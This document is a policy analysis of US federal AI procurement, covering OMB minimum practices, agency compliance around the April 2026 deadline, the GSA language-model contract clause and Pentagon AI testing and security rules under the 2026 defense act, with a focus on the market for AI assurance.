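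GAO's formal recommendations address agencies' failure to write down what they learned. VA staff did not document the lessons from the suicide-prevention tool they abandoned, though the department had several other AI purchases in the same field. None of the four agencies had a policy requiring officials to collect such lessons. OMB had told agencies to share contract language and other resources through an online repository run by GSA, but officials at all four said they were not prepared to do so. GAO recommended that each agency require officials to collect lessons, and all four agreed. Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

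This affects the cost of assurance as well as its quality. If each office drafts its own test terms, a vendor may need a different report for every customer and lose the savings from reusing one across contracts.

### Compliance after the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The table gives some of the results.

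| Agency | High-impact uses | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | Filled in every compliance field; retired four other uses or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | 1 | Reported full compliance |
| NASA | 1 | Said safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | 2, plus 1 retired | Met some requirements; gave no information on appeals |
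| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Had not met every requirement; reclassified another use as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 reclassified as not high-impact | No longer had to apply the practices to them |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | None identified | Had nothing to report |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | Had posted no new inventory |

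VA's total is partly due to its work running hospitals, and its list includes tools for colonoscopies and breast exams. It also shows that a large agency can report on dozens of systems by a deadline. It is less clear how much testing is behind those reports. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has nine fields on risk management for deployed high-impact AI, and seven are multiple choice. One records whether the agency has done pre-deployment testing, but the form has no field for who did the testing, what it found or how much it cost. The inventories can therefore show that an agency claims to have tested a system, but not whether any company earned money from the test.

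Agencies can keep using a system without following the practices mainly by running it as a pilot, getting a waiver or deciding that it is not high-impact. Waivers were rare in April. FedScoop found one in use, which excused an Energy Department document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department had not classified the tool as high-impact.

Waivers are rare because they take a lot of work. The chief AI officer has to conclude in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system, that compliance would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer also has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew the certification every year, and the agency has to publish a summary. Deciding that a use isn't high-impact takes less work. OMB's use memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact,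 and an agency that disagrees has to document its reasons and publish a summary, but it doesn't have to renew the decision every year. Counting waivers will therefore miss much of the AI that escapes the testing requirement.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring policy, gave agencies a broad argument for reclassification. It advised them that AI for evaluating job applicants usually isn't high-impact, even though OMB presumes that AI used for employment decisions is. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasons that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's judgment generally justifies the decision, and the AI is not its principal basis.

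OMB's definition leaves some room for this, but under it, AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Anex-Ries told FedScoop that a tool can summarize and assess candidates, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without having to meet the minimum practices. Several agencies have used similar logic in their inventories. OPM's argument is reasonable when an official checks the evidence independently, but much weaker when a busy manager takes the top name from a ranked list.

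Staff cuts make that independent check harder. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes an Agriculture Department technology official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An agency that skips tests because it has human reviewers should have to test more if it loses them. But the classification won't change unless someone revisits it, and the staff who would do that may be among those who left.

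Homeland Security's updated AI policy broadens exemptions by letting the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its directive, including bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). OMB's conditions for waiving the minimum practices should still apply, so the change probably matters most for the rules the department set itself. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

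Reporting at Homeland Security remained poor well after the deadline. In October 2026, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford 2026) argued that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Homeland Security uses some of the government's most sensitive AI, including Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify people from photographs. Demand for independent testing ought to be strongest for such systems.

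Formal extensions have mattered little under the 2025 use memo, whose section on high-impact AI has no procedure for requesting them. Under the Biden-era rules, agencies that could not meet the December 2024 deadline could ask for more time, according to Biometric Update's *Federal departments agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy*. Several agencies ran late under the 2025 memo, and FedScoop did not report that any had shut down a system as a penalty.

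### Young rules and light terms

It is arguably too early to judge the current policy. The purchasing memo has covered new solicitations for a little over a year, and VA leaders told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award. Many contracts now in force therefore predate the memo. The new terms should spread as agencies renew those contracts, even without stricter enforcement.

The argument is weaker for the minimum practices. Anex-Ries points out that agencies have been working on similar requirements since March 2024, and calls that "a pretty decent runway". Vendors also need requirements to last so they can spread the cost of testing, but OMB replaced one purchasing memo within seven months, and the language-model memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

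Defenders also argue that light terms get useful AI into service sooner. OPM's director said failing to adopt AI may be compromising the "efficiency and quality" of federal hiring, and OPM's chief information officer said the new advice was for "overly cautious" agencies. OMB likewise wants the minimum number of requirements that will support trustworthy use. The argument has some merit. A tool that helps veterans get their benefits can't help them while an agency spends two years buying it, and excessive paperwork could drive away the small firms that might have built it.

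FEMA saved time on its planning tool by giving up the tests it wanted, and by February 2026 it had retired the tool. GAO doesn't say why, so the missing tests may not be the reason. VA kept 90 high-impact uses running through the deadline, which suggests that the minimum practices need not slow an agency much. OPM reminded agencies that a high-impact label does not prohibit adoption.

Lighter terms could increase spending on assurance if they led agencies to buy much more AI. If AI purchases doubled and the share subject to an enforced testing requirement fell by a quarter, spending on assurance would rise by half. If that share fell by half instead, spending would not change, and agencies would be using twice as much AI with the same amount of paid testing.

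## The GSA contract clause for large language models

In the fall of 2026, GSA turned OMB's instructions on buying AI and language models into contract text. Clause 552.239-7001 gives the government a right to test the language models it buys and requires vendors to report some changes that make the models worse. But its testing terms don't require anyone to hire an outside tester, and the drafts dealt far more with protecting the government's data than with testing models.

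The clause can affect purchases by many agencies. GSA intended it for its government-wide contracts, including the schedule contracts, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

### From first draft to final text

GSA released its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6. It gave companies two weeks to comment and planned to add the clause to all new and existing schedule contracts through a mass modification, Refresh 31, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). After companies objected, GSA extended the comment period and postponed the clause to Refresh 32, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). On June 17, GSA published a heavily revised draft and took comments until August 3.

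GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation, which let it use the clause before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately and may add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause took effect on October 19. GSA then planned to add it to the schedule contracts through Refresh 34 on November 6, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It is unclear whether GSA met that date or how many vendors have accepted the clause. GSA has not set dates for the formal rulemaking, which will include another round of public comment.

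| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor provides AI to the government or uses it in performing a GSA contract | A language model processes government data, with exceptions such as models embedded in common commercial products | The government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Political neutrality | "Unbiased AI Principles", with a ban on partisan judgments | Principles and ban remain | Reasonable efforts toward factual, objective answers |
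| Foreign AI | Ban | Screening based on risk | Some rules on origin and control, with exceptions for certain open models |
| Other companies behind the product | Main contractor answers for all of them | Duties attach to four roles, such as developer and integrator | Duties attach to subcontractors that handle government data and do certain AI work |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
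| Vendor's liability for decommissioning | Reasonable costs | Costs up to a cap | Up to 25% of the affected order |

GSA relaxed most of these terms but kept its right to test and strengthened its right to suspend.

### Who does the work

The next table covers the terms that could lead to assurance work.

| Term in the final clause | Who does the work | Who outside the vendor might earn money |
|---|---|---|
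| Automated government tests | Agency runs them; vendor makes best efforts to supply tools and interfaces | Testing firms and software companies, if the agency hires them |
| Time to evaluate a replacement model | Vendor gives access; agency tests | The same firms |
| Notice within seven days of finding a harmful change | Vendor | Outside evaluators, if the vendor wants help |
| Notice within 72 hours of a material violation of the clause | Vendor | Mostly lawyers |
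| Summaries of an AI agent's recorded actions | Vendor | Makers of monitoring software |
| Reasonable efforts toward factual answers | Vendor, often relying on the developer | Outside evaluators, if the vendor wants evidence |
| Subcontractor attestations and due diligence | Main contractor and subcontractors | Lawyers and supply-chain specialists |
| Suspension of a model | Agency | Nobody directly |

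None of these terms requires a third-party assessor. A vendor can do nearly all its share with existing staff.

### The right to test

The government may run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that it can test the system as configured for its own users. An agency's chatbot may have different filters, instructions and attached documents from the version the developer tested, so the developer's results may not apply to it.

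The March draft required vendors to provide the tools and interfaces for these tests, but the final clause requires only that they make their best efforts to do so. The change probably makes little difference when a vendor already lets software send questions to its model. It could matter more when the model is built into an office product and the vendor would have to create a way to test it.

This right is the part of the clause most likely to bring assurance firms new customers, but those customers would be agencies, and the clause doesn't fund their testing. GSA already tests models for its own chat platform. The agencies that GAO examined were short of technical experts, and agencies aren't required to run tests. The right also covers only automated assessments, so it favors companies that sell benchmarks and testing software over those that sell red-teaming by human experts. An agency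 that wants human red-teaming would be wise to negotiate for it separately.

The March draft treated the government's benchmarks as government data, so vendors couldn't train their models on them and the government didn't have to reveal them. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), a trade group, objected to undisclosed evaluation methods in its August comments. Vendors have a fair complaint if they can lose business over a test they can't examine. An agency could answer much of the objection by publishing its methods and scoring rules while keeping the test questions secret, so that vendors can't tune their models to the questions.

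Agencies can also test a replacement before they lose the old model. The vendor must make reasonable efforts to offer both at once for at least 30 days when the new version is major and 15 days when it is minor. Suppose VA uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits. VA could ask both models the same thousand questions and refuse the new one if it gave worse answers.

Thirty days is a short time to do this from scratch. Federal contracting is slow, so an agency that wants outside help needs a tester under contract before the notice arrives. Assurance firms could benefit, because a standing contract brings steadier income than a single audit.

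The guarantee of an evaluation period is weaker when an agency buys through a reseller. If another company controls when the model is retired, the reseller only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which told developers on September 30 that one of its Claude Sonnet models would retire on November 30. An agency using that model through a reseller would have had more than seven weeks, enough for a 30-day evaluation. If a developer gave two weeks' notice, the agency might have only about a week.

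### Notice of harmful changes

Vendors have seven days to report a material change that increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes answers less accurate. They must describe the change, its purpose, how they evaluated it and any harm they found. This information can help an agency decide whether to run its own tests.

The seven days start when the vendor identifies the change, so the agency may hear about it only after using the weaker model. A vendor could release an update on a Monday, discover on Friday that it weakened the guardrails, and tell the agency the following Friday, 11 days after the release. A vendor that doesn't test its updates may never discover the problem and so never have to report it. The rule would create more demand for assurance if it required specified tests after every update.

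The March version gave vendors 72 hours to report security incidents to the government's cybersecurity agency. The final clause instead gives them 72 hours to tell the contracting officer about a material violation of the clause itself. A vendor that broke the testing terms would have to report it, but wouldn't have to hire anyone to look for violations.

Vendors must also provide a summary of an AI agent's recorded actions, including which models it used and which sources it consulted. The March draft required this regardless of what the system already recorded. The final version covers only functions that the system performs and records, and lets vendors develop missing features after award. It also includes a warning that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The warning is sensible, because a record of what an agent did may not show why it did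 it. The records could still create demand for monitoring software, since someone has to review them.

### Suspension and the 25% cap

The new wording lets the government suspend a model "at any time". In the earlier drafts, a suspension lasted until the vendor dealt with the performance problem, which gave the vendor a reason to pay for evidence that its fix worked. The change gives agencies more power but may create less demand for testing, because good test results may not protect a vendor if the government can suspend its model for any reason.

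If the government terminates an order for cause, the vendor can owe up to 25% of the order's value for decommissioning. On a $1 million order, that is $250,000, less than the $300,000 price of the cheapest limited audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. If a $500,000 audit would eliminate a 10% chance of termination, the order would have to be worth $20 million for the audit to pay for itself, counting only decommissioning costs. If termination would also cost the vendor a 40% profit margin on the whole order, the audit would pay for itself at about $7.7 million.

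The cap therefore gives vendors with small orders little reason to buy an expensive audit. It also protects small firms from a bill that could ruin them. The Association for Competitive Technology had raised concerns in its comments about these firms' exposure to decommissioning costs. A cheaper standard test would work better for them than unlimited liability.

### Subcontractors and open models

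In March, GSA proposed making the main contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI, even companies that hadn't signed the contract. The June draft divided the duties among developers, operators, integrators and service providers. These companies might still not be parties to the main contract, as *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) noted. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that integrators, which build other companies' models into their products, can't guarantee a model's neutrality or make its developer disclose intermediate steps.

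The final clause narrows the range of subcontractors covered to those that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. Nvidia had asked for a similar limit, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The main contractor must make best efforts to vet these subcontractors, and can use flow-down terms, subcontractors' attestations and records of due diligence to show compliance.

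An attestation is a signed statement, so it costs much less than a test but is much weaker evidence. The Pentagon found this when it relied on contractors' attestations about their own cybersecurity. A cautious contractor might hire someone to check a subcontractor's claims to limit its own risk under the False Claims Act, but GSA leaves that decision to the contractor.

Open models posed a different problem because a contractor can download one without dealing with its developer. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, said the June draft's flow-down duties for developers of open-weight models were unworkable. Will (2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

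GSA responded by defining three terms. A fully open model has public weights, code and training data. An open-weight model has public weights but keeps its training code and data private. Open components are pieces of language-model software under an open-source license. Contractors don't have to pass the rules on foreign origin and control down to suppliers of fully open models or open components, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

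The distinction makes some sense for assurance, because outsiders can inspect a fully open model's training data for problems that would be very hard to find from the weights alone. But the exception concerns where a model comes from and who controls it, so a contractor might pay a supply-chain specialist to trace the owners of an open-weight model without learning how well it answers questions.

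### Objections and concessions

Companies objected to much more than the testing terms in the March draft. GSA had asked for an irrevocable license to use the AI for any lawful government purpose during the contract. It had also proposed barring systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies, an issue also central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* warned that vendors might create expensive government-only versions of their products. Separate versions would also reduce spillover to commercial customers.

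By June, GSA had added protection for vendors' trade secrets and existing intellectual property, along with written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC welcomed the narrower license but wanted a phased timeline. GSA instead put the final clause into effect about three weeks after issuing it. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause, but GSA kept it.

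The final clause still overrides vendors' policies and terms of service that conflict with it. Ross Nodurft, whose trade group includes technology companies, saw many improvements but said several areas of the clause could still keep companies out of the government market.

Advocacy groups reacting to the clause worried more about politics than about making testing tougher. The Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and two other groups named the unbiased AI principles as a key concern. GSA then removed most references to the principles, although vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods on request. Anex-Ries called the result a better balance but told Will that an official could still use the remaining terms to coerce a vendor.

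Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She wants requirements that contractors and the educated public can understand. Testing firms also need a clearer requirement, because they can't design a sound test for a term that nobody has defined. Two firms could measure different things and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

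The duty to provide factual answers has a similar weakness. Vendors must use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. A reseller doesn't train the model, so its reasonable efforts may amount to choosing a good developer and setting up the product properly. OMB's memo on language models already requires basic documents about the model, and a reseller might offer those as evidence of its efforts. A contract would create clearer demand for testing if it set an accuracy target and named a test.

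### Data protection and testing

By a rough word count, about half of the March draft's operative text covered data ownership, handling, security and portability. A little over a quarter covered performance, testing, harmful changes and documentation. The paragraph on the government's own tests made up about 6%. Word counts are a crude measure, since one sentence can create a large market, but the later versions focused even more on data. GSA renamed the clause to refer to safeguarding data within language models and made subcontractors' duties depend on whether they handle that data.

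Much of the resulting work will probably go to security and privacy specialists. At the end of a contract, for example, vendors must permanently delete government data, including copies in fine-tuned model weights and search indexes, and document the deletion. Lawyers have also found work, with at least eight firms publishing client alerts about the drafts or the final clause.

Data protection can also make safety work harder. The March draft called for "eyes off" procedures, under which vendor staff could look at government data only when strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents. This protects veterans' medical details, but fewer people at the vendor will see conversations in which the model gives dangerous advice. The draft also barred vendors from using government data to improve their models for other customers, so a vendor couldn't use a failure uncovered by an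 agency to train its commercial product. Jessica Tillipman told Will that the government was still struggling to protect sensitive information while keeping products effective. GSA adopted a definition, much like one she had proposed, that protects records revealing how the government works.

Agencies can make up for some of the lost monitoring by reviewing conversations themselves or hiring a firm cleared to see them. Such reviews could become a specialized market if agencies pay for them.

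The clause's testing terms may also spread to private contracts. Zava recommends that companies copy two of them together: advance access to a new model and the right to run their own tests. If many did, assurance firms could find more customers among private companies than in government. But even GSA settled for "reasonable efforts", and most companies have less bargaining power than GSA.

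## Defense requirements for testing and securing AI

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has far more detailed rules for testing AI than civilian agencies do. But these rules mostly govern what the department's own staff check. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress ordered the department to write security requirements for AI vendors but set no deadline.

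### Evidence before fielding

The department tests new systems in two main ways. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specifications while engineers are still building it. Operational testing checks whether typical users can do their jobs with it in realistic conditions. For software that spots enemy vehicles in drone video, developmental testers might run it on stored images, while operational testers would have soldiers use it in bad weather, with the vehicles hidden under camouflage nets.

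A 2024 manual from the Pentagon's chief operational tester adapts this approach to AI. Navy engineering officer Sean Courtney (2026) describes the manual in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. According to the paper, testers examine the model by itself, then as part of the larger system, and finally in operational use. The government's test data must be independent of the contractor's training data, so that the test shows how the model handles new cases. Program managers also need a way to detect and respond to changes in performance after fielding.

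Testers can combine their results in an "assurance case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is trustworthy enough for particular conditions. The case for the vehicle detector might cover deserts in daylight but not snow. Each military service decides how much evidence is enough. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts when aircraft engines need maintenance. If the Navy adapted it for ship turbines, Navy testers would not even have to read the Air Force's evidence. Repeating the work might bring testing firms more business, but it would take up the time of scarce experts.

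Vendors know the most about how they built their models, but program managers can't count on getting that information. Courtney recommends that contracts require standard documents about models and datasets. The Pentagon's AI office has a Responsible AI Toolkit to help staff apply the department's ethical principles, but the military services have not adopted it uniformly.

A newer instruction on software took effect on September 8, 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that each part of the department must set risk requirements for its AI-enabled capabilities, verify before deployment that those capabilities perform well enough, and keep monitoring them in use. Teams that use AI to write software have to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a human must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

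The instruction also calls for contractual guarantees that AI tools approved for the department's own software development won't share government data or use it to train outside models. Vendors will probably notice this part of the instruction most. Like much of GSA's clause, it protects data but doesn't show whether the AI works.

### Autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials for autonomous weapons. It also requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that this doesn't require a human to control every shot. A commander could assess an area and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself.

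Three senior officials normally have to approve such a weapon before formal development, and three have to approve it again before fielding. This gives vendors a reason to invest in good tests, because a weapon that fails review can't be fielded. But the directive covers only weapons, so it doesn't help an official buying an office chatbot or maintenance-planning software.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Under the 2026 act, the department must notify Congress of a waiver within 30 days and explain why it was granted and how long it is expected to last. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring another notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected. Otherwise a temporary exception could continue for years without much scrutiny.

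On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. It is unclear whether the department has done so.

### The 2026 defense act

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) almost every year to set defense policy. The fiscal 2026 act became law on December 18, 2025. The table gives the deadlines in the act's three main sections on AI security and assessment.

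| Section | What the department must do | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide AI security policy | June 16, 2026 | Deadline passed; result unclear |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on its AI security practices | August 31, 2026 | Deadline passed; result unclear |
| 1513 | Write a security framework and apply it to vendors | None | No known vendor rule |
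| 1513 | Update Congress on its progress | June 16, 2026 | Deadline passed; result unclear |
| 1533 | Set up a team to oversee AI assessment | June 1, 2026 | Deadline passed; result unclear |
| 1533 | Choose organizations to lead on particular uses of AI | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Finish a standard assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

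The department may have met all the 2026 deadlines without the public knowing, because the act requires it to report to congressional committees. Basumallik and colleagues similarly found no public evidence of whether the department had set up a committee on advanced AI, required by another part of the act, by April 1. This secrecy also affects vendors, who can't budget for requirements they haven't seen.

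The section 1512 policy must address attacks such as jailbreaks, tampering and prompt injection, in which someone feeds a model malicious instructions. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring the Defense Department's AI. These duties fall on the department, according to the text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). But the accompanying report must analyze commercial security tools the department could use, and that analysis might help the companies that sell them.

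Section 1533 could lead to more testing. A team led by the head of the Pentagon's AI office must write standards for performance, documentation and testing, and the department must then assess every "major" AI system. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) defines a major system as one that has at least 500 users in the department each year, affects an important information system, and supports military operations or other department functions. Systems used only for research or testing are excluded.

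This threshold could miss some of the most dangerous systems. The mandatory assessment would not cover a targeting tool with 40 operators but could cover a personnel chatbot with 5,000 users. Basumallik and colleagues similarly object that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. They also think the schedule may be too slow for AI. A model in use when the act passed could be out of use before its assessment is due in January 2028.

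The act doesn't require the department to hire outside assessors for this work. It also requires the team to write procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so firms may have fewer tests to sell.

Section 1532 bans the department from buying or using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, its owner High Flyer, and other suppliers tied to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The secretary can grant case-by-case waivers for purposes such as research or counterterrorism, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The ban also applies to contractors' use of the listed AI, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, so a contractor may need to find out which models its suppliers' products contain. Like GSA's rules on foreign AI, the ban creates work for supply-chain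 specialists rather than testers.

### Security rules for vendors

Section 1513 is the part of the act most likely to make vendors pay for assurance. The department must write a framework to protect AI from threats such as insiders, poisoned training data, tampering and theft. It must then require vendors to follow the framework by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement or taking "other similar action".

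The requirements depend on risk. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the strictest requirements, for the most capable AI, must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. A leading developer might have to spend heavily to protect its model weights to that standard, while a company selling a small model that sorts invoices should face much lighter rules.

The department must evaluate commercial platforms that continuously monitor and assess AI, which may give vendors a chance to demonstrate their products. The act also includes software for evaluating an AI system's trustworthiness in the technology that must be protected. A small company that develops test software for the Pentagon could therefore have to meet the security rules. That requirement is reasonable because the software may hold secret test questions or have access to the model, but the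 cost of compliance could keep some testers out of the market.

The framework must, as far as feasible, build on existing programs such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how contractors protect sensitive government data. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) predicts that the new rules could help set security standards well beyond defense. Outside assessors would gain customers if the department required independent checks. But the act doesn't require such checks, so the department could let vendors attest to their own compliance.

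The final rules could take years. Courtney writes that the framework was due within 180 days, but in section 1513 that deadline applies only to the progress update. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says changes to purchasing regulations can take two to four years or longer. Counting from the act's passage, the rules would arrive between late 2027 and late 2029, or later. CMMC began with the fiscal 2020 act and wasn't final until the fall of 2025. At that pace, AI vendors would get their final rules in about 2031.

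The new security requirements could also miss leading AI companies that work under other transaction agreements for prototypes. The act covers companies that have "a contract or other agreement" with the department, which seems to include these agreements. But they fall largely outside the purchasing regulation, so amending its defense supplement wouldn't automatically change them. To apply the requirements, the department would have to write the security terms into each agreement or issue a separate rule.

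### The push for speed

The department must also weigh the benefits of security requirements against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. In a January 9, 2026 memo that described military AI as a race, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues think Congress may have to press the department to take security seriously.

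The memo requires the AI office to arrange for vendors' latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying AI. Courtney says that getting approval to run software on a military network routinely takes three to six months or longer. The department could close the gap by automating its tests or by skipping them, but only automation would benefit companies that make testing software.

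These requirements may have become easier to skip, because the memo created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive those not set by statute. The chief tester's AI manual is department policy, so the board may be able to waive parts of it. It can't waive sections 1512, 1513 and 1533, because Congress enacted them. That makes them more valuable than they look, even though they let the department decide most of the tests and security rules.

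The Pentagon has also weakened the office that wrote the manual. In 2025, Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation roughly in half, saying an internal review had found redundant and nonessential functions that slowed weapons delivery. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the administration's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

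Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told DefenseScoop that halving the office "speaks for itself". Khlaaf also worried about the Pentagon's new agreements with four leading AI companies, because the department had made the awards in much less time than testing and risk assessment usually take. Based on public evaluations, Khlaaf thought the companies' models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military uses.

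The department can reasonably defend the timing. These were prototype agreements, and DefenseScoop noted that some experimental projects might not require testing. An agency can sign an agreement first and test the prototype before anyone relies on it, and it may need the agreement to get enough access for a good test.

Khlaaf's objection is stronger once a prototype becomes an everyday tool. One of the January memo's priority projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give staff access to AI at every classification level. Khlaaf also pointed to Grok, which praised Hitler after xAI changed its instructions. A test at the time of award would not have caught that, so the department needs to test again after important changes.

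Testing that takes too long also causes problems. If the vendor retires a model before its evaluation ends, the military has paid for evidence about a product it can no longer use, and its staff may have spent months with a worse one. This is a good reason to make tests faster, but it isn't clear that cutting the number of testers would do that.

Congress has put some limits on the cuts. Section 1507 of the 2026 act bars the department from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless it gives Congress a specified certification. This protects some government testers but doesn't guarantee new work for private firms.

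### Proposals in the 2027 act

The House passed its fiscal 2027 defense bill by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing that bill with the Senate committee's version in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The terms below are therefore proposals that could change or disappear in the final act.

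The Senate committee wants to put the autonomous weapons review into law and add testing standards. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. Liang reports that the chief tester's office would have to ensure that weapons work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The committee would give the office more to do while the administration proposes cutting its budget by two-thirds. The House version leaves more decisions to the Pentagon, which would have a year to update its policy.

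The Senate bill would also create a central repository of incident reports, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Liang says the repository would include failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could make testing better and cheaper, because testers could start with problems that had already happened. If one unit's drone mistook a tractor for a tank, testers could check whether other drones made the same mistake.

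The Senate bill would require contractors that use AI to submit an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of what is in an AI system, before award, according to a summary in PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Contractors would have to provide updates within 48 hours. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) has the same time limit and covers software, data and hardware. If someone found a hidden flaw in a popular model, the Pentagon could quickly work out which of its systems used that model. The requirement would create demand for software that tracks components, but it wouldn't require anyone to test them.

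The Senate bill would also provide up to $50 million in grants to help small businesses pay for CMMC assessments, with a maximum of $100,000 each, according to PRIA. The grants would support AI assurance only if the department added AI security to the certification, but they show how Congress could require a check without making small vendors pay the whole cost.

### A tiered certification for defense AI

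Courtney proposes a way to combine speed with testing. A joint board led by the Pentagon's AI chief would sort models into three tiers:

- Low-risk office tools, such as chatbots and document summarizers, would get automated security and performance checks within 72 hours.
- Tools that support missions, such as logistics planners and aids for intelligence analysts, would get a 15-day review when one service wanted to use a model that another had certified.
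- Autonomous weapons, targeting systems and other safety-critical AI would need a full assurance case.

The first two tiers would fit within the January memo's 30-day target, while the third would have no fixed time limit. The Navy could then reuse the Air Force's evidence on the maintenance model and test only what was different about ships.

Courtney's AI bill of materials would list components and describe the model's performance and known biases, its training data and history, the government's legal rights to use it, and the results of red-teaming. It would accompany the model from one service to another.

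The most important proposal for assurance firms is to make red-teaming mandatory in every AI acquisition program. Courtney says that neither the testing manual nor the 2026 act makes red-teaming a formal phase of model testing. A system could therefore do well in ordinary tests and still fail when an enemy tries to fool it. Red-teaming would find many of these weaknesses, but vendors couldn't always fix them. Courtney quotes guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which acknowledges that attacks on AI currently outstrip defenses. The board would have to decide which weaknesses it could accept.

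The proposal also includes quarterly joint reviews for the Pentagon's priority AI projects and annual updates to the assurance cases for all fielded AI. This would provide steady work, but government staff could do much of it themselves.

Courtney gives no cost estimate and calls this a limitation. The services, particularly the Navy's testers, may also resist giving up control. To reassure them, Courtney suggests returning certification to the services if the board misses its own deadlines during its first 18 months.

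Another weakness of the tiers is that people can use the same model for very different things. A chatbot might pass the 72-hour check for summarizing documents, and an officer might later ask it to help plan a strike. Someone would have to notice the new use and send the chatbot back for a stricter review.

### What vendors must do today

A company that sells the Army a model for reading maintenance reports must meet CMMC if its contract requires it, but that certification covers the protection of government data and doesn't test the model's accuracy. The company also can't use banned foreign AI in its work. Its testing duties depend mainly on what the Army wrote into the contract.

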